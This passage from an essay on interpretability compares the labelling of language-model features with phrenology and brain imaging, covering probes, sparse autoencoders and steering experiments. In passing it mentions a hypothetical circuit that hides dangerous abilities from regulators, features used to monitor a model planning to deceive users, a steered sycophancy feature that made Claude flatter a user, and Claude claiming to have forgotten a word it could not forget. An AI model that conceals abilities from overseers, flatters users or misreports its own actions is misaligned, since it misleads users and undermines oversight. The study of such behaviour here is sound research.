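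Smith later wrote that he had been too cautious and should have said outright that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. He now thinks the objection that it commits the homunculus fallacy was probably always fatal, at least to versions where each direction has a single meaning. The fallacy is named after the little person whom a bad theory of vision places inside the head to watch the pictures from the eyes. Such a theory still has to explain how the little person sees. Similarly, if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we have to ask how the feature understands the concept.

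This objection may be less damaging than Smith suggests. Dennett himself pointed out that little people in the head are harmless if each has a simpler job than the whole person. An Arabic feature that adds up the signals from a few dozen letter detectors does not have to understand anything. A researcher therefore risks the fallacy only by stopping at the label without tracing what activates the feature. Smith still sees sparse autoencoders as useful tools for exploring a model, though not as a way to find the single correct list of its variables.

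The Arabic example does not challenge the claims about response and representation. A feature may respond only to Arabic and represent it without explaining how the model recognises it. The strong feature hypothesis, however, extends the category claim to everything in the model. Smith's counter and chess program are direct evidence that this does not have to be true.

### Finding a part and knowing what it does

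In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues argue that many interpretability researchers find a component that affects a behaviour and then treat the behaviour as explained. A full explanation would also specify what the component does and how it works with other components, step by step, to produce the behaviour.

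Their main example is a model's memory for facts. Researchers had found that the middle layers of a GPT model carry factual information, but a later study found that knowing where a fact was stored did not tell them where they could edit it effectively. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers had misunderstood what these layers do because nobody had worked out the steps between the question and the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) similarly reports that even with strong evidence that a concept is stored in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by changing another part.

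Hughlings Jackson had made this point about speech in 1874. Vilas and colleagues give a more recent example, in which neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech but understood what each one does only after proposing a sequence of computational steps. They recommend explaining a system at three levels, following the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio: what task it performs and why, what procedure it uses, and how its parts carry out that procedure. Labelling a feature identifies a part and names a task, but doesn't describe the procedure.

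*Trading places*, a column for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, describes "localization illusions", in which researchers wrongly tie part of a network to a function because of an intervention's results. They can't test every combination of interventions, because even 20 parts give more than a million sets to silence. The column argues that neuroscientists should worry about this too, since they still use the same methods on brains, largely because they don't yet have better ones.

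Hu and colleagues describe what is missing in more detail, setting out five principles preceded by a "principle 0" about measurement. Applying these to the feature labelled "God" would raise questions such as the following.

| Principle | Question about the "God" feature |
|---|---|
| 0. Results depend on how researchers measure | Would a different dictionary, or different text, produce the same feature? |
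| 1. The choice of unit is a hypothesis | Is one direction the right thing to study, or a group of them? |
| 2. Information can be present but unused | Does anything later in the model depend on this feature? |
| 3. Having an effect differs from having a particular role | Does it supply the topic, the solemn tone or something else? |
| 4. Roles depend on one another | Which parts drive the feature, and which parts respond to it? |
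| 5. Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the unit | Does a retrained model have the same arrangement, perhaps in different parts? |

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things they call features: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit (a group of parts that together produce a behaviour).

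Principle 3 matters most for labels, and Hu and colleagues illustrate it with zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silenced one region of the brain, the birds' song was disrupted at once. When they destroyed the region permanently, the birds lost their song but later recovered it. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits that receive signals from the region. Someone who had seen only the first experiment might have concluded that the region produces the song.

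Experiments on language models can produce the opposite error, in which an important part looks unimportant. If a researcher removes some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, later components partly make up for the loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a case of overdetermination, in which each of several pathways is enough to produce the same behaviour. It argues that researchers can then find many incompatible explanations that fit their experiments equally well.

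Several interventions together can reveal more than a single intervention can. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which cells in both halves of the brain prepared for a movement while the animal waited to make it. Researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A single intervention would have shown only that the region is involved in movement. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say in advance what a component does, and to predict where a change should have an effect and where it should have none.

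They also trace how neuroscientists learned to make these distinctions. Around 1970, some thought that individual cells might represent whole objects, and Charles Gross and colleagues reported cells that responded to faces. Later researchers, including Haxby, asked what many cells represent together, and others studied how this activity changes over time. Experiments with damage and electrical stimulation then confirmed that face-selective regions matter for seeing faces, but left open what those regions compute. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers who studied artificial vision networks repeated much of this history. They found units that detected particular objects, then discovered that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task, although changing some of the selective units affected what the network produced.

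In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes that individual neurons are understandable after all, even in very large models. On this view, superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in an early vision model, and much of the confusion came from flaws in the model's design and from weak tools. In an improved version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. If this working hypothesis is right, researchers will need learned dictionaries less and may go back to labelling neurons, which would make this history more relevant. Even with clear labels, they would still have to find out what each neuron does, and Cammarata does recommend studying circuits and experimenting on them.

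This second charge concerns the use claim. Silencing a feature can show that the model depends on it, but not that the model uses it as the label suggests. The security features in Claude Mythos Preview are an example of the difference.

### Taking the vocabulary from the researcher

Some researchers look for states in a model that correspond to belief, desire and intention. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) explains that they usually list the typical properties of, say, a belief, and then search the model for something that has them. One such list requires candidate states to be mostly true, fit together, occur across many subjects and guide the model's output.

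The usual tool is a probe, a small program that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. For belief, researchers might give it the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican", marked true, and for "Russia is smaller than Hungary", marked false. If it can then sort new statements into true and false, they infer that the model represents truth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls this essentially the same method as the pattern analysis that neuroscientists apply to voxels. Kanwisher and Yovel's objection to Haxby's conclusions, that a system may not use the information researchers can read from it, therefore applies to probes too.

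Williams and colleagues recount that one team described its probe as extracting a model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that such probes generalised badly. A probe trained on positive statements failed on negative ones, so it might correctly classify "Paris is in France" but misclassify "Paris is not in Germany". Other researchers responded with better sets of statements and with interventions that changed whether a model treated a statement as true. More recent work found two directions instead of the expected one. The first tracks truth in general, and the second also depends on whether the sentence is positive or negative.

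Friedman and Duede doubt that better probes will be enough. Almost every true statement in the sets used to train probes is also reasonable and widely believed by experts, so a probe could have learned either of those properties instead of truth. To find out which it learned, researchers would need statements on which truth and expert opinion differ, and these are hard to collect.

The two philosophers also distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept during a trial that a client is innocent, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent, so it meets many of the criteria for belief. The difference appears only across situations, because acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief should change only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine internal methods with tests of behaviour in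 many settings. They cite a 2017 neuroscience paper by John Krakauer and colleagues, which argued that the brain cannot be understood without careful study of behaviour.

The critics' clearest example of a vocabulary that came from the researcher involves Othello, a board game in which one player plays black and the other white. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and then looked for a representation of the board in its activations. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, did poorly at predicting whether each square held a black or a white disc, and they needed a more flexible probe. Neel Nanda and colleagues then classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe worked very well.

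The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so a black disc counts as "mine" when Black is about to move and as "yours" one move later. To recover the colour from this information, a probe has to reverse its answer on every other move, which a weighted sum can't do. "Mine" and "yours" are more useful for choosing the next move than "black" and "white", the obvious words for someone looking at the board.

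The parallel with Gall is close, because he started from everyday traits much as the researchers whom Friedman and Duede criticise start from belief and desire. But the Othello case shows that researchers can catch the mistake. Hermann, Gessell's imaginary Kantian, could find a neural correlate for any category he liked. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, compared two sets of categories on the same model with the same kind of probe, and one set did clearly better. They could make the comparison because somebody had thought of a second set, which is easier to do for a board game than for psychology.

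An algorithm finds dictionary features before anybody names them, but Vilas and colleagues argue that such bottom-up methods still have assumptions of their own. Researchers decide which components to analyse, which inputs to use and how to interpret the results. They also choose the size of the dictionary. As Williams and colleagues note, a larger dictionary tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to decide which version is right.

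A familiar word can also hide differences that matter. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that researchers might all label "deceptive". One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third declines to diagnose chest pain and tells the user to get emergency help. All three conceal information, but developers would want to remove only the first. Gall's label for courage similarly covered both a robber and a good soldier.

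The probes for truth raise doubts about the representation claim, because nobody can yet be sure which of several overlapping properties the model represents. The Othello example concerns the category claim. The black and white discs were really on the board, and a flexible enough probe could recover their colours, but colour was not the simplest way to describe how the model tracked them.

### Reading activity backwards

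Someone writes a label by looking at the text that activates a feature. People who use the label usually make a reverse inference, concluding that the concept is present because the feature is active. Researchers who work on language models have known about this problem for years. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) cites Poldrack's warning and describes how its researchers tried to avoid the error, though they were interpreting brain scans rather than model features.

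This objection may still apply to features, even though many are far more selective than Broca's area. Suppose, as an invented example, that a concept occurs in 1 of every 10,000 passages, and that a feature is active on 90% of the passages that contain the concept and on 0.1% of the rest. In a million passages, the numbers would be roughly as follows.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
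|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Concept absent | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.083$$

The concept is present in only about 8% of the passages that activate the feature. The Bayes factor is 900, compared with 2.3 for language in Broca's area, which is very strong evidence by any convention. The concept is still unlikely to be present when the feature is active, because it is so rare overall. For half of the activating passages to contain the concept, the feature would have to activate on no more than about 1 in 11,000 of the passages without it.

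The usual ways of labelling and testing features can easily miss this. If the feature responds most strongly to passages that contain the concept, the 20 strongest passages may all contain it, and the person writing the label would see no false alarms. A test with equal numbers of passages with and without the concept could also miss the problem, since 99.9% of the passages that activated the feature would contain the concept. A random sample of all the passages that activate the feature would reveal the problem, because about 11 in 12 would not fit the label.

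How often a feature is right also depends on how common the concept is in the text. In a collection where 1 passage in 10 contains the concept, the same feature would be right 99% of the time. A "God" feature could therefore be reliable on sermons but unreliable on ordinary chatbot conversations. The same problem affects anyone who uses features to watch for rare events, such as a model planning to deceive its users. They can reduce false alarms by counting only strong activity, but may then miss some genuine cases.

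Real labels have left out inputs that activate a neuron and included inputs that don't. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for individual neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended to be inactive on days that did not follow "on". Another, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as much to big or major ones. Someone relying on that label could have concluded that a text described a minor change when it described a major one.

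Defenders of learned dictionaries could answer that those were neurons and that dictionary features are cleaner. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested dictionary features selected, much as in an imaging contrast, because they were more active on reasoning than on other text. The researchers inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. For the rest, they had a language model write counterexamples. Some contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, for instance by imitating someone thinking aloud. Others reworded the same reasoning and suppressed the feature.

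The fourth charge is against the response claim, especially its second half, that the feature is inactive when the concept is absent. The counterexamples show that many of these "reasoning" features respond to words and styles that usually accompany reasoning. They don't show how often the features would mislead someone in practice, because the researchers wrote the texts to make the features respond wrongly. To find out, someone would have to take ordinary text, check every passage that activates a feature, and count how many contain any reasoning.

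## The defenders' case: where the comparison fails

The researchers who made the "reasoning" features misfire had an advantage over Gall and most neuroscientists. They could write a new text, run the model on it and read the feature's exact strength on every token. Defenders of feature labels can accept that many labels are wrong and still argue that people who study models are much better placed to find the errors. The table lists the main differences they can cite.

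| | Gall's organs | Brain imaging | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | The shape of the skull | Blood oxygen, averaged over many cells | Every activation, exactly |
| What they can change | Nothing | Very little, mostly in patients who already have electrodes | Any feature, on any input, as often as they like |
| Where the parts come from | Traits that somebody noticed | Usually contrasts between tasks | An algorithm, before anyone names them |
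| Number of parts | 27 | A few hundred regions at most | Up to 34 million in one dictionary |
| What shaped the system | Evolution and experience | Evolution and experience | Training on human text |
| How to test a new label | Find more heads | Run another scan | Write another prompt |

### Exact access

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein write in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs" (large language models). A researcher can record every activation, change one number and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. Nobody can do this with a brain. Even the patient who saw faces distort had electrodes only where his doctors needed them, and the current may have affected distant regions.

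Goldstein and Levinstein use the Othello model to show why this matters. A probe could predict the board from the model's activations, but the model may have stored only the list of moves, and the probe may have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from those moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that the probe's output showed a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it. This is strong evidence that the model was using the information the probe had found.

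Exact access to a model's activations corrects Gall's first error, the use of a poor measure, but it helps less with his categories. Hermann, the imaginary Kantian, could have had perfect access to a brain and still have searched it for Kant's faculties. Access to the activations is also not the same as access to the features, because a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations only approximately. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this kind, reports that its sparse autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features the researchers went on to label therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, even though the activations themselves could be measured exactly.

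### Parts first, names later

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, none of which had a name when training ended. They argue that this protects researchers from mistakes like the one about Othello, where people assumed that the model would represent discs as black or white, because the dictionaries are trained only to rebuild the activations and researchers don't have to guess beforehand what the model represents.

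Sparse autoencoders may still miss the right categories. Templeton and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, which found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 board features from an Othello model.

The researchers' best example of an unexpected discovery comes from a test in which they asked Claude to forget a word. A model of this type can't do that, but Claude said it had. The researchers looked at which features were active just before the answer and noticed one that is usually active on passages about dilemmas and inner conflict. When they raised it to twice its maximum strength, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not really forget. They write that they might not have thought to look for such a feature.

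Researchers still use everyday words to name the features once they have found them. Somebody called this feature "internal conflict" after reading passages about characters unsure what to do, but it might instead track hesitation or a style of storytelling. Gessell made the same complaint about brain networks that researchers extracted without psychological categories and then named "control" and "visual". Finding the parts before naming them makes it less likely that researchers have invented them to fit a word, but it doesn't make the word more accurate.

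The size of the dictionaries supports the defenders less than it seems to. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Amodei counts over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. But 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were "dead" (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), which leaves about 12 million. Researchers also choose the size of a dictionary in advance, and phrenologists could likewise add faculties to their list.

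Still, a long list allows narrow labels, which are easier to prove wrong. The label "memory" fits almost everything people do, whereas very few texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, so a list of the active features rules out a great deal, though it may also miss much of what the model represents. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that only just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have features of their own. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, so the absence of a feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

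### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The most famous feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded most strongly almost entirely to references to the bridge, and more weakly to things that included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in six other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each case, this feature had the highest average activity in the dictionary. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

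To measure how well the label fitted, they had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples on which the feature was active, from 0 for text with no relevance to the label to 3 for a clean match. Examples with strong activity scored very well, but scores fell as the activity weakened. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that at the feature's median strength the text is "irrelevant" to the bridge by this scale. The post argues that naming the feature after its strongest examples is like calling water "the drowning liquid".

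Templeton and colleagues anticipate this objection by arguing that very weak activity probably means little and that the strongest activity affects the model's behaviour most. A reader commented on the post that the model might still use the weaker activity for something else. The post's author shared this worry and suggested that people interpreting features could ignore any activity below about half the maximum. That would make the label more accurate but leave the weaker activity unexplained.

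The researchers then tested the feature by steering, which meant fixing it at ten times its highest recorded strength. Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to the company's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Nobody had instructed the model to talk about the bridge or trained it on extra text.

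These results support some of the four claims that a label can imply much better than others. The response claim holds well for strong activity but poorly for weaker activity. The researchers also report trouble measuring how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present, though the results with translated sentences are a good sign.

The evidence for the representation claim is better. The feature responds to a Greek sentence, a Chinese sentence and a photograph, which have no words in common, so it can't simply be responding to the English name. If it stood for San Francisco sights in general, it should respond about as strongly to the city's other sights.

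The experiment supports the use claim because the researchers wrote the label from the inputs alone, and it then correctly predicted the effect on the output. Gall's labels never passed a test like that. But the researchers set the feature to ten times the maximum, far outside its normal range, in conversations where it would usually have been inactive. The experiment shows that the feature can make Claude talk about the bridge, but not how much it contributes when Claude answers an ordinary question about San Francisco.

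The same study has better evidence that Claude ordinarily uses a less famous feature, which is active on computer functions that add numbers. When Claude worked out the result of code containing such a function, this feature was among the ten that contributed most to the answer. When the researchers strengthened it on code that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and said that the function returned a sum.

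The category claim is still unresolved. The smallest dictionary has a feature for popular tourist attractions, which is active on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. Claude might sort the world into individual landmarks, attractions, or both. Steering can't settle this, because strengthening either kind of feature could make the model mention the bridge. The answer also depends on whether different dictionaries find the same features.

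### Categories learned from human text

Language models learn from text that people have written, which gives defenders an argument that Gall could not have used. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from next-token prediction. Writers refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by its name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or as the orange bridge across the strait. A model that connects these descriptions to the same bridge can use what it has learned from one description to predict what follows another. Training will also push the model to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves its predictions.

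People organize their writing by everyday categories, so learning those categories should help a model predict the writing. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. Templeton and colleagues were not surprised to find features for betrayal, flattery and dangerous AI, since the model's training data surely included many stories about them.

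Nothing comparable shaped the organs that Gall was looking for. He was looking for the power that makes someone brave. People also learn what "courage" means, and their brains must store that knowledge somehow, but it is separate from bravery, since a coward can understand the word.

This distinction also limits the argument for models. Training on human text makes it likely that a model represents courage, flattery and deceit, but its feature for flattery may not be what makes it flatter people. Chalmers raises this problem about a feature labelled "sycophancy". Someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the label might refer to the concept or to the trait. When Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for sycophantic praise to five times its maximum, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched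 genius. This shows that the feature can produce flattery, but it doesn't show whether Claude's everyday flattery comes from it. The researchers also warn that knowing about lies is different from lying.

Beckmann and Queloz go further and argue that a feature like the one for the bridge amounts to "conceptual understanding", the ability to connect the many forms in which something appears. They ask whether the feature is active when the bridge comes up, whether it reaches its strongest activity only then, and whether changing it changes the output. The bridge feature passes all three tests, partly because the second concerns only the strongest activity. Conceptual understanding is the lowest of their three levels of understanding. The higher two are knowledge of facts that connect concepts and a grasp of general principles, such as the Fourier method that a small network learned for modular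 addition.

Locke might have objected that "understanding" here only renames the ability. Beckmann and Queloz have a partial answer, because their account also implies that a model should not learn a distinction that never helps it predict text, however natural the distinction seems to people. Researchers could test this by looking for exceptions.

The defenders do not conclude that models think as people do. Some features match no human concept, and models often solve a problem by several routes at once. To add two numbers, a language model may use one mechanism to find the last digit and others to estimate the size of the sum, then combine the results. Plenty of human text explains how to carry the one, but these models apparently use a different method. The argument from human text is therefore much stronger for the subjects covered in a model's training text than for the steps the model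 takes to reach an answer.

### Beliefs and desires

A perfect list of a model's active concepts would not be enough for some purposes. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or a rule against it. Chalmers therefore wants to interpret models through propositional attitudes, such as believing that a war has begun or wanting one to begin. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a model's most important attitudes.

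Sparse autoencoders could supply part of this record by listing the active concepts, but researchers would still have to find out how the model combines them. Chalmers describes a step toward this by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to match names with countries. Together, the probes could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. The method works in small artificial worlds, and only for things the model treats as true. Chalmers knows of no comparable method for goals.

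Some philosophers, notably Patricia and Paul Churchland, consider belief and desire too crude for a science of the mind. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to refine these concepts. He also proposes broader versions that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and aim for 70. He expects to keep the link with action, which is that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants.

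This link makes beliefs and desires more useful than a list of faculties. Someone who attributes a particular belief and goal to a model has to predict what it will do, and that prediction can be wrong. But if even a thermostat has attitudes of this kind, it is no great discovery that a model has them. It is more interesting to ask which ones the model has, and to answer that Chalmers has to distinguish belief from mere acceptance, which is the difficulty Friedman and Duede described.

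Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world but call the evidence for beliefs and desires inconclusive. They worry mainly that a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour. They consider two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own goals, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different answers. Either reply could be used to explain away contrary evidence, as the phrenologists did. To guard against this, researchers could measure how a model's strategy in a game changes when someone rewords the instructions, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest.

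### Labels as tools

Some defenders doubt that a label has to identify one of the model's own categories. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, the software engineer Goedecke argues that a pattern of activity exists "only" to the extent that it helps people predict something. People call one chatbot more obsequious than another without knowing which activations are responsible, just as they describe one another without knowing about neurons. Goedecke sees no reason to hold descriptions of models to a stricter standard than descriptions of people.

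This view still excludes many patterns. Goedecke, who can't read German well enough to recognize the verbs, imagines a mind reader who knows the language. The mind reader could combine Goedecke's reactions to various strings of letters to find a pattern of brain activity that occurs whenever a German verb appears, but the knowledge of verbs would be the mind reader's. A powerful probe could similarly "find" a concept that a small model doesn't have. Goedecke therefore advises people to trust a pattern only if strengthening or weakening it changes the model's behaviour.

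Researchers who keep dictionaries for exploration have a similar attitude, and Smith is among them despite his criticism. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary takes a lot of compute to train but little to use afterwards, since one or a few well-chosen prompts are often enough to find a relevant feature. For several features, they also used the same few prompts to build a direction without the dictionary, subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for another. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. But probes usually learn from many more examples, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the dictionary's advantage would matter in practice.

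Quick tests also make it easier to correct a label. One feature in the study was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It might have represented Python errors or spelling mistakes. But it was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, and inactive when "rihgt" appeared in an English sentence. It was active on division by zero, too, which involves no misspelling. The researchers settled on "code error", and added that the feature probably didn't cover every kind of error. When they set the feature to a strongly negative value, Claude predicted the output of a faulty program as if the bug weren't there.

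Spurzheim also revised labels, changing Gall's organ of murder to "Destructiveness", but no experiment had prompted the change. The researchers have an advantage over him because each of their new labels had to pass a test that the previous one had failed. They can't give this much attention to 12 million features, though, and most labels come from a language model that has read a few passages. Replacing a label may also be much harder for a developer once people have relied on it to decide that a model is safe.

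The pragmatic view doesn't require proof of the category claim, and phrenology fails its standard, since bumps on the head predicted nothing in the 2018 scans. But a label that is useful for one purpose may be useless for another. "Golden Gate Bridge" is an excellent label for making Claude talk about the bridge, but a poor guide to what Claude is reading about unless the feature is strongly active.

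### Language models label monkey neurons

Neuroscientists have begun to borrow the labelling method. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used it to describe 438 neurons in macaque V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, and 205 in V4, a later visual area. They worked with digital twins, which are artificial networks trained on other recordings to predict how each neuron responds to an image.

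For each neuron, the twin selected from 1.2 million photographs the 15 predicted to excite the neuron most and the 15 predicted to excite it least. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for these images and then summarized what each set had in common. The summaries for V4 described combinations of shape, colour and texture. An image generator turned the summaries into new pictures, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

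In V4, the new pictures drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and the result in V1 was similar. Randomly chosen photographs did so for only about 10% of neurons. This test is more demanding than checking a label against the examples used to write it, and it includes a null baseline. But it doesn't show whether other kinds of picture would excite the neuron just as much. The same twin chose the original photographs and judged the new ones, so a mistake in the twin could produce a wrong label and then confirm it. Lad and colleagues did not repeat the test on living neurons.

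Descriptions of what makes a neuron less active worked less well. Pictures based on them worked for 97.6% of the neurons in V4 but only 56% in V1, perhaps because the patterns that matter in V1 are too simple and fine-grained to put into words. Neuroscientists already describe V1 neurons well with Gabor functions, which are formulas for small striped patches with a particular angle and spacing. So a neuron's response can be well understood even if no everyday word describes it.

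## Are the labelled features really in the model?

The fold of cortex that Broca examined existed whether or not he was right about its function. A dictionary feature comes out of a training run in which a researcher has chosen the text, the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty. The comparison with phrenology may therefore understate the problem with naming features, because even a good name could refer to something that the analysis itself produced, whereas Gall's doubtful names at least referred to real pieces of brain.

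A labelled feature should count as really in the model only if it depends on something the model learned in training and researchers who repeat the analysis find it again. Being able to measure the feature is not enough, because a feature is a direction, and anyone can measure how far a model's activity points in a given direction, even one picked at random.

### The dead salmon and the random network

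A brain-imaging analysis can find a response where there is none. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time marked some of the fish's voxels as responding to the photographs.

A dead brain has no activity, but the scanner's measurements still vary at random. The noise in any one voxel rarely follows the timing of the photographs by chance, but the software tests every voxel. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, about 10 will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. Keeping the risk of any false positive in the image below 5% requires a threshold of 0.05 / 10,000, or 1 in 200,000, for each voxel. With a correction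 for multiple tests, the salmon's apparent responses disappear.

Critics later found errors in brain imaging that this correction does not remove, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several. Research groups got different results when they used the same scans to answer the same question. Some standard procedures produced more false positives than they should have. Some researchers chose voxels because their activity matched people's behaviour, then used the same data to report how good the match was, which exaggerated the match. Using a separate localizer scan, as Kanwisher did, avoids this last mistake.

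The same paper describes a version of the salmon experiment using BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. At each layer they found the main directions along which the activations varied, and checked whether each one correlated with how positive the review was. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to pass, which accounts for little more than 1% of the variation. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant with it.

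Their second result is harder to dismiss. A simple probe trained on the random network's activations could distinguish positive from negative reviews better than chance, even on sentences it had not trained on, so its success was probably not just luck. A random network still turns "superb" and "tedious" into different lists of numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers go with praise. The information in the activations comes from the words, and the network has not computed the sentiment.

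Anyone who runs such a probe on a trained model should therefore compare its accuracy with both guessing and the accuracy of a probe on a network with random weights. When the researchers made this comparison, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others became much smaller. Researchers can create a random network with a few lines of code, but neuroscientists can't make the same comparison because they have no way to randomize the connections in a living brain.

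### Several explanations for one model

Researchers can't use random baselines to choose between explanations that fit a trained model equally well. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. Correcting for multiple tests and collecting more data both reduce the risk of being misled by chance, but neither can separate explanations that predict the same data.

Many different summaries can fit the same activations, so researchers who only read a model's activations can't easily tell whether the features they label are really in the model. Experiments that change the activations don't always settle the question, because models often have backup pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, who searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, including in random networks.

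For a sparse autoencoder the problem can be worse, because the loss may favour the wrong explanation. Consider again a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. Suppose that each direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, and that the model represents a red circle by adding "red" and "circle". A dictionary with six entries can reconstruct this exactly from two entries, each with strength 1. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only its "red circle" entry. Researchers usually require every entry to have length 1, and the sum of "red" and "circle" has length √2, so this entry needs a strength of √2. The sparsity penalties are

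$$\text{six entries: } \lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$$

$$\text{nine entries: } \lambda\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\lambda$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, so the nine-entry dictionary has the lower loss, even though the model represents colour and shape separately. Running more pictures through the model would not change this. Researchers could learn more from an experiment, such as changing only the colour direction and checking whether the model's answers about colour change in the same way for every shape.

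*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a simplified substitute for the model. Researchers would state in advance which questions they need to answer with the substitute, then report how often it is wrong and how it compares with specific alternatives. This approach lets researchers show that one list of features is worse than another for a stated purpose. Like Gessell's instrumentalism about mental categories, it does not assume that one true list exists.

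### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

The usual evidence for a feature is that a language model can use its label to predict when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this evidence depends on the model being studied having learned anything. (A transformer is the type of network most language models use.) They studied open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

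They made several random versions of each model. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input, and randomized everything else. They also used copies saved before training began. As a control, they kept the trained model but gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared.

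They trained sparse autoencoders on all these versions and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested the labels. The main test was fuzzing, the yes-or-no test with marked tokens. Its score is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

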